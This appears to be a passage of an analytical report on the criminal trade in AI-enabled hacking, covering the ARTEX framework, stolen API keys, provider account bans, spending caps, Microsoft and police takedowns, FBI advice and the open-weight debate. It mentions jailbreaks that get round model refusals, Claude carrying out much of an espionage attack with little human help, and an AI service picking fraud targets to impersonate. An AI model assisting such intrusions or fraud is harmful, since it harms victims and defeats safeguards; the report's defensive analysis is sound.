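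The number of visible ARTEX installations has grown since the developer withdrew the original. The FBI cited a count of more than 1,600 in early November. By December, researchers had identified 8,427, of which 7,596 had first appeared after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). These counts cover only control pages that anyone on the internet can reach, so they miss installations behind a firewall. They may also include installations run by security testers and researchers, or ones that moved from one internet address to another. The number of criminals using ARTEX could therefore be much lower or higher.

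At least one copy of ARTEX, a ready-to-run package, contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the user's computer. People downloaded the package about 9,000 times, but researchers found only 62 internet-facing installations running it between 2 and 4 November. According to YAC News, a Cloud Security Alliance note found no public report of anyone using the backdoor.

This is a particular danger for beginners, who are the most likely to want a package that needs little setup and the least able to check what is in it. Criminals have to trust software from strangers, as users of malicious agent skills do. An outsider who controlled the user's computer could take whatever the user had stolen, along with any API keys stored there.

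The paid market still matters when frameworks are free, because running a model costs money. CrowdStrike believes that the South Korean attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. The groups that Amazon observed used stolen API keys to access the AI that searched for more keys. Free attack software may therefore reduce what criminals will pay for a branded chatbot while increasing demand for cheap or stolen access to models. ARTEX PRO's sellers can still offer convenience or support, but they have to compete with copies of the original.

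### Whether attacks have increased

Some people who respond to break-ins say they are seeing more of them. Rubin told Sabin that there were "more active attacks than ever", and John Hultquist of Google said that some firms that help victims were turning cases away because they lacked staff. Both work for companies that sell security services, and neither said how many of the attacks involved AI, or how many came from people who couldn't have carried them out before.

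Other causes can produce a surge. In November, attackers infected about 178 major websites through a single supplier in less than a day, with no apparent use of AI. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking ARTEX to that month's outages at Microsoft, several banks and the US aviation authority, which people on social media had connected with the FBI's alert. The causes identified so far were separate technical faults.

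## Measures against the criminal trade

An attacker who uses AI needs a capable model, a way to run it, and enough time in the victim's systems to complete the attack. Many attackers also rely on a seller for the model, access to it, or the software around it. The table groups the main measures by which of these they take away.

| What the attacker loses | Who can take it away | Usual way round |
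|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer, through refusals and screening | A jailbreak or an open-weight model |
| The account or key | The provider and the key's owner | Another stolen account or key |
| The seller | Courts, police and the companies that host the seller's websites | A rival seller or free software |
| Time to act unseen | The target organisation | Working faster than the defenders respond |

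### Refusals and account bans

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests, screen what users send, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Attackers keep finding jailbreaks, so refusals alone aren't enough. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company finds misuse through automated tools, its own staff and outside partners. Investigators then work out what the user was doing, and the company bans the accounts involved.

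Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3 percent) had used AI for preparation, such as writing malware, and 54 (6.5 percent) had used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. Anthropic rated 33 percent of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 percent in the second six months.

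Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail about them, so they aren't a fair sample of all the accounts it banned. People who use a model for longer and more complicated attacks probably leave more detail. The rise from 33 to 56 percent could be due to more dangerous users, better models or better records, and the figures aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

The study also found that counting the different techniques an attacker uses, a common way of judging attackers, no longer works well. The least skilled users used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. An espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30, about as many as some medium-risk users, but it received the maximum risk score because Claude had carried out much of the attack with little human help. A better warning sign is software that lets the model go from one stage of an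 attack to the next without a person.

Published threat reports let other companies look for the same methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of them used Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. It was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. Stronger safeguards may explain why there was only one, but so could restricted access or undetected misuse. The report deliberately presents the most notable cases, so it can't show what typical misuse looks like.

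A banned user can open another account or buy a stolen one, sometimes for as little as 10 cents. Attackers can also split their work across several companies' models, as the attacker in South Korea did, so that each company sees only part of it. Providers therefore have a good reason to share what they find.

Providers can no longer see what an attacker does once the attacker runs an open-weight model. Pogorelec points out that even on a rented server, no provider checks the requests, keeps logs or bans accounts.

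### Leaked keys and spending caps

Stolen keys let attackers use commercial models under someone else's name, so the owners of those keys can also disrupt the trade. They can search their code and public web pages for exposed keys and revoke any they find. Pogorelec advises treating a leaked AI key as seriously as a leaked Amazon cloud key. Searching public pages won't find keys that malware took from an employee's computer, so a firm should also replace every key stored on an infected machine.

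A spending cap limits the damage from a theft that nobody has noticed. In an invented example, a thief gets a firm's key at 6 p.m. on a Friday and uses $500 worth of a model's time every hour. Someone at the firm revokes the key at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. Without a cap, the thief has added $31,500 to the bill. If the firm had set a monthly cap of $1,500 and already spent $600, the most it could lose is

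$$\min(500 \times 63,\; 1{,}500 - 600) = \$900$$

The thief would reach the cap in less than two hours. The table compares the cap with other protections, using the same invented figures and assuming nobody at the firm uses the model over the weekend.

| Protection | Largest loss by Monday morning |
|---|---|
| None | $31,500 |
| Monthly cap of $1,500, with $600 already spent | $900 |
| Credential that expires after an hour | $500 |
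| Daily cap of $100, with $40 already spent on Friday | $360 |

A cap also stops the firm's own product from working once the thief uses up the allowance. A budget that only sends a warning email wouldn't have helped in this example, since nobody read email until Monday. If the provider takes an hour to add up charges, the thief can spend another $500 before the cap takes effect.

Short-lived credentials avoid some of these problems, but the firm's software needs a way to request new ones. A thief who steals the means of requesting them can keep getting fresh credentials. Limiting what each credential can do therefore helps too.

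Spending caps protect the key's owner much better than they protect the thief's targets. At the $5 per target assumed earlier for MONST3R-AI, a key bought for $50 with only $900 left to spend would still cover 180 targets. The key's price would then come to about 28 cents per target instead of 5 cents.

### Court orders and arrests

Microsoft has brought civil lawsuits against sellers, which it can do before it knows who they are. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how a group the company calls Storm-2139 collected exposed customer credentials from public sources. The group used them to enter AI services, changed what the services could do, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful content. Much of this content was sexual imagery, including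 fake intimate images of celebrities, so the case concerned stolen AI access more than hacking with AI.

The court let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to police in the US and elsewhere. Some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers blaming each other, and others published the lawyers' personal information.

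Microsoft took the group's reaction as evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact". The reaction suggests the members were frightened, but doesn't show how many stopped selling. There seems to be no public report of a judgment or conviction in the case since then.

A later case led to arrests over EvilTokens, a Telegram service that cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month, far more than most criminal chatbots. According to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026), the service first helped customers get into email accounts by tricking victims into entering a code on a genuine sign-in page. Entering the code approved the attacker's device, so the attacker never needed the password and could keep access even if the victim changed it.

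The AI then searched the stolen inbox for discussions of payments, identified the people who could approve them, and suggested whom to impersonate. Microsoft said this work used to take criminals days or weeks, and linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. That is better evidence that the product works than most sellers of criminal AI can offer, but it doesn't show how many victims lost money or how much the AI contributed.

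In September 2026, with a court's permission, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled another 150 domains. OpenAI was among the companies that helped. London police arrested two men on suspicion of money laundering and making articles for use in fraud, then released them on bail while the investigation continued. Microsoft called the men alleged operators of the service and thought other people may have supported it.

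### What happened to supply

It is too early to say whether the EvilTokens takedown reduced this kind of fraud. Nobody seems to have published a count of stolen keys for sale before and after the Storm-2139 lawsuit, but other sellers were offering them in 2026. The best figures on the effects of such actions come from cases against related services that didn't sell AI.

The group Storm-1152 sold fraudulently created Microsoft accounts. Microsoft seized its websites in December 2023, and sign-up traffic then fell by about 60 percent, roughly the share of sign-ups Microsoft had found to be abusive. But the group tried to set up new infrastructure, and Microsoft went back to court in July 2024.

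Tycoon 2FA was a phishing service that captured login sessions so that customers could get past a second login check. An international operation disrupted 330 of its domains on 4 March 2026. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that phishing linked to the service then fell 92 percent from its average before the operation. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) gives a less impressive picture:

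| Period | Tycoon 2FA phishing attempts that Okta detected |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 11,199 |
| August 2025 | 5,982 |
| Month before the takedown | 885 |
| Rest of March 2026 | 1,470 |
| April 2026 | 631 |

April's figure is 94 percent below July's, but only 29 percent below the figure for the month before the takedown. Most of the decline in Okta's data happened before the police acted, and attempts rose for a few weeks afterwards. Okta sees only attacks on its own customers, while Microsoft sees far more email, so both accounts may be accurate. But a percentage fall after a takedown means little without the earlier trend.

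The service also moved quickly, and Okta found it on new networks within one or two days. Some of the people behind its attacks appear to have switched to tricking victims with sign-in codes, the method that EvilTokens sold. Okta doesn't conclude that takedowns are pointless, and these figures don't show that they are. Rebuilding takes money and time, and some customers may not return. But when customers can switch suppliers, the volume of one service is a poor measure of the remaining harm.

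In June 2026 Microsoft also took down hundreds of servers and domains that criminal gangs used, including those spreading StealC, the password-stealing malware that FakeGit installed. This could reduce the supply of stolen accounts to several sellers. Okta still found working AI keys in data that criminals released in August, although malware may have collected some of that data before the takedown.

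### The FBI's advice for target organisations

An organisation can reduce the time available for an attack, although it can't control which model the attacker uses. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, widens the agency's November warning about ARTEX to automated AI attacks in general. US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI, as Constantin (2026) explains in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, so the title doesn't mean that the attackers have a new kind of system. The notice says such campaigns have targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October, but it names no victims.

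The FBI lists signs of an attack, such as several accounts created within seconds, or the word "artex" in file names and in the labels that software sends to a website. It also lists 102 internet addresses that attackers have used. These signs help to catch careless attackers, but anyone can change a label, and some attackers have used reassuring words such as "authorized". Cloud companies reassign addresses, so the FBI advises checking an address before blocking it. The behaviour of AI agents is harder to disguise. They make decisions quickly, alter a failed request and try again, and use new passwords as soon as they find them.

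Noisy attacks used to give defenders more warning than they do now. A person who made hundreds of clumsy attempts would often set off alarms days before reaching anything valuable. ARTEX is noisy too, but it can finish within hours, so an early alarm is of little use if an analyst doesn't read it until the next morning.

The FBI recommends automatic containment, in which software immediately revokes stolen credentials and isolates affected computers, and security staff review its decisions afterwards. A false alarm might only inconvenience an employee by cutting off a laptop, but it could hurt patients if it cuts off a hospital's records. An attacker might also trigger false alarms deliberately to cause such disruption. It makes sense to automate actions that are easy to reverse and leave the most disruptive ones to people.

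Other parts of the advice give an attacker fewer ways in. Automated attacks often combine several small configuration errors to gain administrator privileges. The FBI suggests first fixing the errors that lie on a path to important systems, even if a standard list rates them as minor. According to the FBI's November alert, ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old employee applications, so an organisation first needs a complete list of its internet-connected systems. Attackers also looked for Windows computers without a particular security program, which is a reason to protect every Windows computer.

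The notice also covers a company's own AI tools. Any system that reads outside material, such as emails or invoices, should be unable to make payments or change records or settings without a person's approval. This defends against prompt injection, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the fraud that EvilTokens helped with, because in that fraud the criminal tries to persuade the person who approves payments. That person would also need to confirm the request another way, such as by calling a number the company already had.

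### Open weights and security-testing tools

The measures against models and sellers work poorly when the tools are free to download. This has led to a dispute over whether developers should publish such tools.

The case for restricting open-weight models is strongest before release, because a developer can't recall copies already downloaded. If the next open model is much better at breaking into networks, delaying its release by even a few months could give defenders time to fix flaws it would find.

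Defenders also use open-weight models. A hospital or bank may be unable to send confidential records to an outside provider, and a researcher studying malware may need a model that doesn't refuse. Restrictions on new models leave thousands of existing ones in circulation, and one country's rules don't bind developers elsewhere. Keeping weights private wouldn't end the problem either, because criminals also misuse commercial models, as Anthropic's bans show.

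The value of delaying the next open model depends largely on how far it would exceed what attackers already have. If open models catch up with closed ones within about a year, as Positive Technologies estimated, a delay would help only if defenders used the time. Anthropic wants to give defenders the most powerful tools first, partly through Project Glasswing, which it was extending to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. This approach keeps some of the benefit of restricting access, but it lets a private company decide who counts as a defender, and small organisations may have to wait.

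Security-testing tools pose a similar problem, because legitimate testers and criminals look for the same weaknesses and differ only in whether the target's owner has agreed. A company that runs a testing service on its own servers can demand proof of that agreement, but a criminal can delete such a check from downloadable software. Autumn-27 said ARTEX was for authorised testing, and withdrawing it did not stop its spread.

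The FBI recommends that organisations use automated testing to find routes to administrator access before an automated attacker does. Traditional tests happen only occasionally and measure how well an organisation withstands attacks at human speed. A ban on automated testing tools would take them away from organisations that follow this advice, while criminals could keep their copies.

A product's legality can instead depend on its purpose. EvilTokens came with ready-made prompts for finding a company's "money movers" and choosing whom to impersonate. An authorised tester would rarely need these from a paid fraud service. The suspected offence, making articles for use in fraud, fits such a product well. It would be much harder to apply to a general testing framework whose developer told people to use it only with permission.
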